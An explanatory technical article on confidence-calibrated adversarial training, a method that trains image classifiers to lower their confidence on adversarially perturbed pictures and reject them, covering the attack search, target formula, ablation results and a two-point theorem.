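# Confidence-calibrated adversarial training: teaching a classifier to reject attacked inputs

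## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the option to reject

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains an image classifier to reject images that have been deliberately altered to fool it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) proposed it in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* as a small change to adversarial training, the standard defence against such images. Adversarial training has two well-known weaknesses, and CCAT addresses both with the reject option, which dates back to work on character-reading machines in the 1950s.

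### Class probabilities and how to fool them

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel for colour pictures), here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce one score for each class. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as class probabilities. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the outputs for a handwritten digit are 0.93 for "7", 0.04 for "1" and close to 0 for the rest, the answer is "7" with confidence 0.93. With ten classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.1, the value when all ten are equally probable.

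Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss on labelled examples. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

A network that does very well on ordinary test images can still fail on nearly identical ones. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it assign a chosen wrong label. They found one every time, and the altered image was usually hard to tell from the original. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. The group called them adversarial examples, meaning inputs that have been slightly and deliberately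 changed so that a classifier gets them wrong.

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the network's classification changed from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with a panda.

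Goodfellow and his co-authors also proposed an explanation for why such tiny changes work, which needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average absolute value m. Shifting every input by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε·m·n. No input moves by more than ε, but the increase in the score grows with the number of inputs, and even a small picture has hundreds or thousands of them.

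These errors also come with high confidence. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Rejecting low-confidence predictions would therefore catch few attacks on such a network.

### Measuring the size of a change

Testing a defence requires a definition of "slightly". The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all changes below a given size, the perturbation budget ε, in a given norm. A norm reduces a list of changes to one number that measures their size. Stutz and his co-authors used four norms on three collections of small pictures: MNIST (28 × 28 pixels, greyscale), SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). SVHN and CIFAR-10 contain colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, and each of the three collections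 has ten classes.

| Norm | What it measures | Budget on MNIST | Budget on SVHN and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any single value | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| L2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 3 | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 18 | 24 |
| L0 | how many values change at all | 15 | 10 |

The 0.03 is 8/255 rounded, or eight brightness levels out of 255. That is still the usual CIFAR-10 budget, for instance in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). The MNIST budget is ten times larger because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. As Goodfellow's group pointed out, each pixel encodes little more than "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits easily after large changes to their grey levels.

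The four budgets permit quite different attacks. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. An L∞ budget of 0.03 lets the attacker change every value by at most 0.03. An L2 budget of 2 allows a change of about 0.036 to every value if the attacker spreads the change evenly. It also lets the attacker change four values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, which the L∞ budget forbids.

### Adversarial training

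The obvious defence is to put adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels. Szegedy's group and Goodfellow's group both tried it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that became standard:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;w),\,y\big)\Big]$$

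Here x is a picture, y its correct class, δ the change, f the network with parameters w, and 𝓛 the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that increases the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep the loss under these worst changes low, averaged over the data. This objective is attractive because it covers every change inside the budget. If the worst-case loss is small for a picture, no permitted change can fool the network on it.

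Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry's group solved it approximately with projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start from the clean picture plus random noise that stays within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, that is, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss.
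4. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε from where it began, or that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 7 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of size 2/255, within a budget of 8/255. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow's group takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained on one-step examples learned to resist only those and failed completely against PGD.

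PGD finds a bad change but not provably the worst one, so the guarantee depends on how good the search is. To test the search, the group restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients of the loss. On MNIST, a network with ordinary training classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. Their adversarially trained network classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack they tried. CIFAR-10 was much harder, at 45.8%. Results have improved slowly since then. *Auto-ART* (2026), a robustness-testing framework, includes ten models from the public RobustBench leaderboard, and the strongest reaches about 71% at the same budget.

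Adversarial training has two common variants. The 100% version, used in the formula above, replaces every picture in each batch with its adversarial counterpart. The 50/50 version keeps half of each batch clean, so the network minimises the adversarial and ordinary losses together. Goodfellow's group weighted the two losses equally as a first guess and did not feel the need to tune the weighting. According to Stutz and colleagues, the 50/50 version does better on clean pictures but typically worse under attack. CCAT keeps the 50/50 split.

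### Where adversarial training falls short

The adversarial training objective does not cover changes larger than the budget ε. When Mądry's group attacked their MNIST network at a range of budgets, it stayed accurate up to 0.3, the size used in training, but its accuracy collapsed at slightly larger budgets. Stutz and his co-authors attribute this to the training target, which is a confident, correct answer everywhere within the budget. They argue that a network has no sensible way to extend that confidence to regions without training examples.

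Adversarially trained networks also have trouble with attacks in norms they were not trained on. The MNIST network seemed to resist L2 attacks reasonably well, but such results can be misleading. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that training against L∞ attacks on MNIST masks the network's gradients for attacks in other norms, so PGD has no useful gradients to follow and misses damaging changes that exist. Even when they trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together, accuracy on MNIST was only about 50% once they added gradient-free attacks to the evaluation.

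Part of this may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it is for a toy problem taken from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals the label most of the time, say 95%, while many weak features are each very noisy and only slightly correlated with the label. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands small L∞ changes, since moving a value from 1 to 0.95 does not alter its sign, but an L1 attacker can concentrate the whole change on that one value and flip it. A classifier that adds up the weak features is barely affected by one flipped value, but a tiny shift to all of them reverses the sum. For suitable perturbation sizes, no classifier's average error over the two attacks can be better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh note that real data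 are far more complicated than this.

Tsipras and his co-authors built this toy problem to show how robustness can reduce clean accuracy. With enough weak features, their sum gives the right label almost always, say 99.9% of the time. To resist L∞ attacks, the classifier has to ignore them and rely on the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time. Real networks lose clean accuracy too. In Mądry's experiments on CIFAR-10, it fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds a substantial loss when it compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture.

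It is less clear that the loss is inherent. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows in linear regression that adversarial training can raise the error on clean data even when a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists. The paper also recovers some of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 with robust self-training, which adds unlabelled pictures and uses a first model's predictions as their labels. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from limited data. Stutz and his co-authors point to another source, which arises when the budget is large enough for the permitted changes to turn one picture into a genuine picture of another class. Adversarial training then requires confident answers that contradict each other.

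### The option to reject

All of this assumes that the classifier must give an answer. Chow (1957) dropped that assumption for machines that read printed characters, and assigned a separate loss to a wrong reading, a refusal to read and a correct reading. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) worked out the best rule for refusing and how the error rate falls as refusals rise.

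Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only when 1 − p is less than c, that is, when p exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), it answers when p is above 0.8 and otherwise abstains. Choosing a loss for rejection is often awkward, but it isn't necessary. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that one can instead fix the share of inputs to accept and minimise the errors among them, and the best rule is still a threshold on the expected loss of answering.

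A neural network's confidence is the natural stand-in for p. In its simplest form, the resulting rule rejects an input if its largest class probability is below a threshold and otherwise returns the predicted class (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025, *Classification with Reject Option*). A higher threshold means fewer errors and more rejections.

However, Chow's argument requires true probabilities, and a network supplies only estimates. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that his rule is no longer appropriate in that case. They also distinguish inputs that are ambiguous between classes from inputs unlike anything in the training data, and they put adversarial examples in the second group. A confidence threshold works best for the first group. Adversarial examples are about the worst case for it, because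 the attacker has chosen them to produce a wrong answer and the network's confidence on them is often very high. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

CCAT trains the network to be less confident on adversarial examples as the perturbation grows, by moving the training target from the correct label towards equal probability for every class. The classifier then rejects any input whose confidence is below a threshold τ. Stutz and his co-authors expected rejection to also work against larger perturbations and other norms, because predicting equal probabilities in unfamiliar regions is more sensible than predicting a label with confidence.

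## Training the model, step by step

CCAT is based on 50/50 adversarial training, but changes what the attacker searches for and which answer the network has to learn for the picture the attacker finds. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, the 2019 version of the paper by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, gives the procedure in 14 lines of pseudocode. For each batch of 100 pictures, the trainer does the following.

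1. Set 50 pictures aside as they are, and attack the other 50.
2. For each of the 50, search within the budget for the change δ that gives the highest probability to any wrong class.
3. Measure the size of δ and turn it into a weight λ, which is 1 for no change at all and falls towards 0 as the change grows.
4. Build a target for the attacked picture: λ parts correct label and 1 − λ parts equal probability for every class.
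5. Compute the cross-entropy for all 100 pictures, using ordinary labels for the clean half and the new targets for the attacked half, and update the network.

Each picture in a batch appears either clean or attacked, not both. The trainer draws the batches at random, so over many epochs (passes through the training data) nearly every picture appears in both forms many times.

Stutz and his co-authors write that training needs the clean half, because attacked pictures alone do not push the network towards correct labels. Most of the targets in the attacked half are close to uniform, so a network could do quite well on them by giving every class a probability of 0.1 whatever the picture.

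The clean and attacked halves also have to be in the same batch. These networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them using the mean and spread of the current batch. At test time, the layers instead use fixed averages collected during training. The 2019 paper calls the mixing important for batch normalisation but doesn't explain why. The likely reason is that, with separate batches, the layers would rescale clean and attacked pictures by different statistics, and the network could come to depend on that. The single set of averages used at test time would then fit neither kind well.

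### What the attacker searches for

The attacker in standard adversarial training maximises the cross-entropy loss, which amounts to pushing down the probability of the true class. In CCAT the attacker solves a different problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{k\neq y}\ f_k(x+\delta;w)$$

Here f_k is the probability the network gives to class k, and y is the correct class. The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes the network most confident in a wrong class.

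The difference between the two objectives matters once the classifier can reject inputs. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker has reduced the true class's probability to 0.05. The remaining 0.95 might all be on one wrong class, or it might be spread over the nine wrong classes at about 0.11 each. The cross-entropy loss is about 3.0 in both cases, so an attacker who maximises it has no reason to prefer either. But a confidence threshold would reject the spread-out case and accept the concentrated one. The CCAT objective is 0.11 in the spread-out case and 0.95 in the concentrated one.

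In 2019, Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot used a similar objective to test classifiers with a confidence threshold, but they ran a separate targeted attack for each wrong class. Stutz and his co-authors take the maximum over wrong classes inside a single search, so a ten-class problem needs one search per image instead of nine. This saves a lot of computation, because the method attacks half of every batch.

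### Computing the target

The target probability for class k is

$$\hat p(k)=\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[k=y]+\frac{1-\lambda}{K},\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

where K is the number of classes and the bracket 1[k = y] equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The exponent ρ is the transition exponent, which controls how fast the target moves from the correct label to uniform. The released code calls it gamma. With K = 10 and ρ = 10, the values are as follows.

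| Size of the change, as a share of ε | λ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.904 | 0.914 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Nearly all of the transition happens in the first fifth of the budget. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.03, changing just one of the 3,072 values by one brightness level out of 255 uses 13% of the budget, because the L∞ norm measures only the largest change. The target for the true class there is about 0.32, so the training lowers confidence even on changes that no person could see.

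The true class keeps the largest share of the target at every distance short of ε, so it never gets less probability than a wrong class. The trainer uses this lowered target even when the attack fails and the network still classifies the perturbed picture correctly.

The loss for the attacked half is the cross-entropy against this mixed target, −Σ p̂(k) ln f_k. Unlike the usual loss, it cannot reach zero. For a uniform target over ten classes, the lowest possible value is ln 10, about 2.30, which the network reaches by giving every class a probability of 0.1. A network that gives a probability of 0.91 to one wrong class and 0.01 to each of the others has a loss of about 4.15. A loss on the attacked half that levels off a little above 2.3 is therefore a sign of success, though someone used to ordinary training curves could mistake it for a failure to learn.

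*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) objects that this target ties the probability of the true class to the distance, but the true class is unknown at test time, so the classifier uses the largest probability instead. On a misclassified input, that probability belongs to a wrong class and need not follow the intended curve. The objection is correct but incomplete, because the target also sets every wrong class to (1 − λ)/K, and the attacker picks the points where some wrong class has the highest probability. Training therefore keeps the wrong classes low where the attacker has searched and the network has fit the targets. It gives no assurance elsewhere, so the quality of the search is central.

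### How this differs from label smoothing

Ordinary label smoothing, an older method, also mixes the correct label with a uniform distribution, but it uses one fixed λ for every training example. With λ = 0.9 and ten classes, the true class always gets 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics* describes CCAT as "adaptive label smoothing" because its λ depends on how far the attacker has moved the picture.

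A fixed λ on the attacked half would be hard to choose. With a high λ, the network would learn to stay confident at the edge of the budget, and a threshold could not pick out attacked pictures. With a λ of 0, it would be trained to be certain on a clean picture and completely uncertain on a nearly identical one. Changing ρ moves CCAT between these two extremes. As ρ shrinks towards 0, λ stays near 1 almost to the edge of the budget, and the targets become those of adversarial training. As ρ grows, λ falls close to 0 for ever smaller changes to the picture.

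The 2019 version of the paper also tried a second formula, λ = e^(−ρ‖δ‖∞), called the exponential transition. The formula in the table is called the power transition. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), which uses CCAT as its example of a classifier with rejection, gives λ as 1 at zero perturbation and 0 from ε onwards. That fits only the power transition, because the exponential λ never reaches 0 and so always leaves the true class a small advantage.

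It also depends on the absolute size of the change rather than its size relative to the budget, so the same ρ has quite different effects on different datasets. With ρ = 7, λ at the edge of the MNIST budget of 0.3 is 0.12, and the true class gets a target of 0.21. At the edge of the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.03, λ is still 0.81 and the target is 0.83, which is much closer to adversarial training with slightly softened labels than to CCAT as intended.

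### The search in detail

The inner search is projected gradient descent with two additions, momentum and backtracking. Each of its 40 steps goes like this.

1. Compute the highest wrong-class probability at the current point, and the sign of its gradient for every pixel value.
2. Blend those signs into a running average, with weight 0.9 on the old average and 0.1 on the new signs. This is the momentum.
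3. Try a step along the running average, then clip the result to the budget and to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Run the network once more on the trial point. If the wrong-class probability has not fallen, move there. Otherwise stay put and divide the step size by 1.5.

The attacker returns the best point found in the search, which may not be the last one. Step 4 is the backtracking. On ten SVHN images, Stutz and his co-authors compared 40 steps with both additions to 40 steps with neither. The full version reached better values in fewer steps and did not oscillate. They say this is why they use it in training, where the number of steps is limited.

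Stutz and colleagues started the confidence attack from either the clean picture or a random point, and the training example in their code release uses the random point. They draw this point in an unusual way, picking a random direction and scaling it so that its largest entry is a random number between 0 and ε, which puts half of the starts within half of the budget. If they drew each of the 3,072 values of a colour picture independently between −ε and ε, the largest would almost always be within 1% of ε, so the searches would all start near the edge, where λ is close to 0.

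The step size is 0.05 on all three datasets in the 2019 paper, but 0.005 in the released MNIST example. The running average starts at zero and takes time to build up, so the first steps move the image by less than the full step size. If a search starts from a clean MNIST digit and the gradient signs never change, it reaches the edge of the budget, 0.3, in 13 steps with a step size of 0.05. With 0.005, it gets only to about 0.16 after all 40 steps. A search with the smaller step size therefore stays fairly close to its starting point, and the random starts have to cover the range of distances. That probably gives the network a more even spread of targets to learn from, though no test of this is reported.

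The remaining settings are ordinary. Stutz and his co-authors trained a ResNet-20, a small network by current standards, with 20 layers and shortcut connections between them. They used stochastic gradient descent for 100 epochs on MNIST and 200 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The learning rate started at 0.1 (0.075 on CIFAR-10), and they multiplied it by 0.95 after every epoch. They used no weight decay, the common penalty on large parameters. They applied random crops and contrast changes to the SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, and random left-right flips to the CIFAR-10 images.

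In the code release, the training examples for CCAT and adversarial training differ little. The CCAT example uses a different attack objective and step size, and adds a loss that accepts a mixed target and the function that computes λ. It sets ρ to 12 on MNIST, whereas the models in the paper use 10, so copying it would not reproduce the paper's setting.

### What training costs

Almost all the computation goes into the search. A plain step of projected gradient descent takes one forward pass through the network to compute the probabilities and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Backtracking adds a forward pass for the trial point. Stutz and his co-authors therefore treat 40 steps with backtracking as equal to 60 without, in effect counting forward and backward passes as equal amounts of computation. On that basis, the computation per training picture in each epoch, including the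 final update, is roughly as follows.

| Training method | Passes per picture |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 |
| 50/50 adversarial training, 10 plain steps | 12 |
| 100% adversarial training, 10 plain steps | 22 |
| CCAT, 40 steps with backtracking on half the batch | 62 |

As published, CCAT takes nearly three times as much computation as 10-step adversarial training on full batches, about five times as much as the 50/50 version, and about 31 times as much as ordinary training. Computing the target adds only a few arithmetic operations per picture. CCAT with 10 plain steps would take as much computation as 50/50 adversarial training, but its search might be weaker. Stutz and his co-authors compared CCAT with adversarial training that also used 40 steps with backtracking on half of each batch, so both methods had the same computing budget in their experiments.

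### Choosing the transition exponent

To choose ρ, the researchers ran an ablation, which varies one setting and holds the rest fixed. They trained a network for each value and attacked it with the same kind of confidence-maximising search, this time with 2,000 steps. They then measured the thresholded robust error, the error rate under attack among test pictures whose clean or attacked version the classifier accepts. They set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean pictures.

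| Training | CIFAR-10, thresholded robust error | SVHN, thresholded robust error |
|---|---|---|
| CCAT, ρ = 1 | 72.4% | 43.0% |
| CCAT, ρ = 2 | 70.6% | 44.2% |
| CCAT, ρ = 4 | 66.3% | 35.8% |
| CCAT, ρ = 6 | 69.8% | 32.8% |
| CCAT, ρ = 8 | 65.3% | 42.3% |
| CCAT, ρ = 10 | 63.0% | 38.5% |
| CCAT, ρ = 12 | 63.0% | 36.3% |
| CCAT, exponential, ρ = 7 | 68.6% | 54.7% |
| Adversarial training | 60.9% | 54.9% |

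On CIFAR-10, the error falls by about nine points between ρ = 1 and ρ = 10 and then stops falling. The error on clean pictures hardly depends on ρ, staying between 8.0% and 9.4%. Even so, the best CCAT network does slightly worse than adversarial training against this attack.

SVHN shows no such trend. The best result is at ρ = 6 and one of the worst is at ρ = 8. Each figure comes from attacks on 1,000 test pictures and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a jump of 9.5 points between neighbouring settings is too large to come from the choice of pictures. It more likely comes from differences between training runs or in how well the attack worked against each network, but the paper reports only one figure per setting, so it is impossible to tell. Stutz and his co-authors still chose ρ = 10 for SVHN because it did much better against perturbations larger than the training budget.

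The exponential transition behaves as expected from the arithmetic above. On SVHN, its result is almost identical to adversarial training's. On CIFAR-10, its clean error is 11.7%, between 8.7% for CCAT at ρ = 10 and 15.1% for adversarial training.

The result was reversed on MNIST, where the exponential transition with ρ = 7 gave a thresholded robust error of 5.7%, against 17.3% for the power transition with ρ = 10. Stutz and his co-authors suppose that the small advantage the exponential transition leaves for the true class helps. Adversarial training beat both versions of CCAT with an error of 0.4%, though this was on the simplest dataset and against the attack it trained on. The exponential results also vary erratically, from 7.8% at ρ = 6 to 5.7% at ρ = 7 and 13.3% at ρ = 8, so it is doubtful that 7 is special.

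Another row in the ablation helps separate CCAT's two changes by using the new confidence-maximising attack but keeping the correct labels as targets. The thresholded robust error was 61.5% on CIFAR-10 and 52.5% on SVHN, within a few points of ordinary adversarial training. So changing the attack does little by itself, and the lower SVHN errors depend on the new targets.

All of these figures are somewhat optimistic. The ablation used a single kind of attack, and adding others raised the error of the ρ = 10 network on CIFAR-10 from 63.0% to 67.9%. The authors also tuned ρ on the same 1,000 test images they used for their main results.

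### Where training goes wrong

The most serious failure is a weak inner attack, because the training curves will not show it. If the search misses a confident wrong answer, the trainer never assigns it a lower target, and the loss on the attacked half still settles near its minimum. Mądry's group had already seen a version of this when networks trained on one-step attacks failed against longer ones. CCAT is more exposed to it because training makes the probabilities nearly flat over most of the budget, so the gradient of a wrong class gives the search little to follow. On the finished CIFAR-10 network, 40 steps from the clean picture, the same number as in training, produced a thresholded robust error of 14.8%, and 2,000 steps produced 40.2%. The shorter search therefore missed most of the confident errors that the longer one found.

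Replacing the confidence objective with cross-entropy also weakens the attack, because the search may then settle on points where the wrong classes share the probability evenly. The network already has low confidence at those points, so training misses the confident errors nearby.

To compute λ, the trainer has to measure how far the point returned by the search is from the original picture, after clipping and in the same norm as the budget. If the trainer used ε as the distance for every attacked picture, λ would always be 0 and every attacked picture would get a uniform target, however slight the change. With the exponential transition, ρ also has to be rescaled whenever the budget changes. Matching the decay that ρ = 7 gives on MNIST requires ρ = 70 on CIFAR-10.

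## Why low-confidence targets might generalise better

Every attacked picture in CCAT's training lies inside an L∞ ball, the set of pictures within the budget ε of a clean one. Stutz and his co-authors nevertheless expected rejection to work against larger changes and in other norms, based on an informal argument about how networks behave outside the ball. They also prove a small theorem, but it concerns accuracy on clean pictures.

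### From the ball to the space outside it

The argument of Stutz and colleagues has four premises.

1. Adversarial training demands high confidence in the correct class everywhere in the ball.
2. A network cannot sensibly extend high confidence in one class to arbitrary regions.
3. It can extend a uniform prediction to any region.
4. With a steep transition, the prediction is already flat at the edge of the ball, so it continues outside.

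Applying the cross-entropy loss at the worst point in the ball trains the network to be highly confident there, but networks often fail to reach that confidence. On CIFAR-10, Mądry's adversarially trained network misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) argues that even a "somewhat good" solution to Mądry's objective makes confidence informative, because the objective penalises confident errors near the data most heavily. The remaining wrong answers tend to have low confidence, so a threshold can reject some of them. Adversarial training therefore already lets a classifier reject some attacked inputs, at least inside the ball, which is part of CCAT's purpose. This fits the ablation on CIFAR-10, where CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training at the training budget. Any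 robustness advantage CCAT has on CIFAR-10 must come from outside the ball.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the L∞ norm. Balls of radius 0.03 around those images leave a gap of about 0.15, five times the attack budget, where adversarial training sets no target. A network that confidently predicts "cat" in one ball and "dog" in the other has to switch somewhere in the gap, and training doesn't determine where. If the network instead predicts a uniform distribution at the facing edges of both balls, it can keep that prediction across the gap.

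The steepness of the transition matters because a prediction that is still changing at the edge of the budget may keep changing beyond it. With ρ = 1, the true class's target falls linearly from 0.19 at 90% of the budget to 0.10 at the edge. With ρ = 10, the target is almost uniform well before the edge. The SVHN ablation supports this a little, since ρ = 10 did much better than ρ = 6 against larger perturbations.

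The assumption that a flat prediction continues just past the edge of the training region is modest, but unseen attacks can go much further. An L0 attacker on CIFAR-10 may change ten values by any amount, and changing one value from 0 to 1 is more than 33 times the L∞ training budget in that direction. The flat region also cannot extend indefinitely in a ReLU network, the usual kind, because the network's confidence provably approaches 1 far enough from the data in almost every direction. The argument therefore needs the uniform region to extend far enough to cover realistic attacks, but none of its premises establish how far the region extends.

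### What the confidence plots show

Stutz and colleagues tested the idea by plotting the probabilities of all ten classes along adversarial directions. For each picture they ran the confidence-maximising attack for 1,000 steps within a budget of 0.03, then followed the resulting direction out to a distance of 0.06. The adversarially trained network becomes confident in a wrong class soon after the distance exceeds 0.03. After a short transition, the CCAT network's probabilities stay close to uniform for the rest of the line, including the part not covered in training.

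A second kind of plot follows the line between two clean MNIST digits, blending one into the other pixel by pixel. Here too, Stutz and colleagues found that CCAT soon gives near-uniform predictions, while the adversarially trained network stays confident on blends that look like neither digit. The line doesn't come from an attack, so it tests a different kind of direction. But it tests extrapolation only in the middle, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the MNIST budget is 0.3, so the balls around the two digits cover at least 60% of the line.

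The plots show that the uniform region extends outwards along these lines, but not that it does so in every direction, and an attacker needs only one exception. The directions came from a search that stopped at 0.03, whereas an attacker with a budget of 0.06 searches the larger ball afresh, in 3,072 dimensions. On CIFAR-10 that search usually succeeds, and CCAT is then hardly better than adversarial training. It does much better against attacks in other norms. So CCAT does extrapolate, but unevenly, and the premises give no way to predict where it will fail.

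### A problem with two inputs

The theorem is about a classification problem whose input is a single number, either 0 or ε. The input is 0 with probability p₀, and then the label is always class 2. Otherwise it is ε, and the label is always class 1. Without an attack, a classifier can be right every time. But the attacker may move the input by up to ε, which is just enough to turn either value into the other.

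Let q₀ be the probability that the classifier gives to class 2 when the input is 0, and q_ε the probability that it gives to class 2 when the input is ε. A perfect classifier has q₀ above one half and q_ε below it. Adversarial training minimises

$$p_0\max\{-\ln q_0,\,-\ln q_\varepsilon\}+(1-p_0)\max\{-\ln(1-q_0),\,-\ln(1-q_\varepsilon)\}$$

The first maximum depends only on the smaller of the two probabilities and the second only on the larger. Moving the two towards each other therefore lowers the loss, and at the minimum they are equal. If both equal q, the loss is −p₀ ln q − (1 − p₀) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p₀. The trained classifier therefore ignores its input and always predicts the more common class, so its error rate is min(p₀, 1 − p₀). If p₀ = 0.7, it predicts "class 2" with confidence 0.7 at both points and is wrong on 30% of clean data.

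Adding clean examples, as in the 50/50 version, does not help. Suppose the classifier has begun to tell the points apart, so that q₀ is larger than q_ε. The attacker then moves every 0 to ε and every ε to 0. The clean and attacked examples together now give label 2 weight p₀ and label 1 weight 1 − p₀ at each point, so the best prediction at both is again p₀. If q₀ is smaller than q_ε, the attacker gains nothing by moving, and the clean examples push the two probabilities back together.

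In CCAT the attacker makes the same moves, but the attacked examples carry weaker labels. With two classes, a 0 that the attacker has moved to ε has a target of (1 + λ)/2 for class 2 and (1 − λ)/2 for class 1, where λ is short for λ(ε), the weight left on the correct label at the edge of the budget. The clean examples at ε have total weight 1 − p₀ and pull fully towards class 1. The average target for class 1 at ε is therefore

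$$(1-p_0)+p_0\,\frac{1-\lambda}{2}=1-\frac{p_0(1+\lambda)}{2}$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target, so the classifier is right at ε if this is more than one half, that is, if λ < (1 − p₀)/p₀. The same calculation at 0 gives λ < p₀/(1 − p₀). These are the two halves of the condition in the proposition of Stutz and colleagues, that CCAT has zero error if

$$\lambda(\varepsilon)<\min\left\{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\ \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right\}$$

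For p₀ = 0.7 the limit is 0.43, and the results are as follows.

| Training | Probability of the correct class at 0 | Probability of the correct class at ε | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 100% or 50/50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% |
| CCAT, λ(ε) = 0 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0% |
| CCAT, λ(ε) = 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.475 | 30% |

The power transition has λ(ε) = 0, so it meets the condition for any p₀ strictly between 0 and 1. The exponential transition does not always meet it. With ρ = 7 at the CIFAR-10 budget, λ(ε) is 0.81, so the condition fails when one class has more than about 55% of the data.

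The condition is not quite sufficient. The calculation assumes that the attacker moves the points, which happens only if the classifier treats them differently. If the classifier gives both points the same prediction, the attacker gains nothing by moving them, so the change is zero, λ is 1, and CCAT trains on the ordinary labels. Training could therefore still produce a classifier that ignores its input, and its loss has to be compared with that of the accurate one. For p₀ = 0.7 and λ(ε) = 0, the combined loss on the clean and attacked halves is 1.07 for the accurate classifier and 1.22 for the constant one. For p₀ = 0.9, the losses are 0.89 and 0.65, so the constant classifier has the lower loss even though the condition holds and it is wrong 10% of the time.

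With λ(ε) = 0, the constant classifier has a lower loss than the accurate one once the common class makes up more than about 80% of the data. The accurate classifier is still a local minimum, so training might well end there. (In the last row of the table, the constant classifier also has a slightly lower loss, and it makes the same 30% error.) The proposition holds for roughly balanced classes, such as those in CIFAR-10.

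### Attacking the two points

Stutz and his co-authors introduce the example as a problem on which CCAT can produce a classifier that is both accurate and robust, while adversarial training cannot. The proof supports only the claim about accuracy, because it uses no rejection threshold and does not evaluate the classifier under attack.

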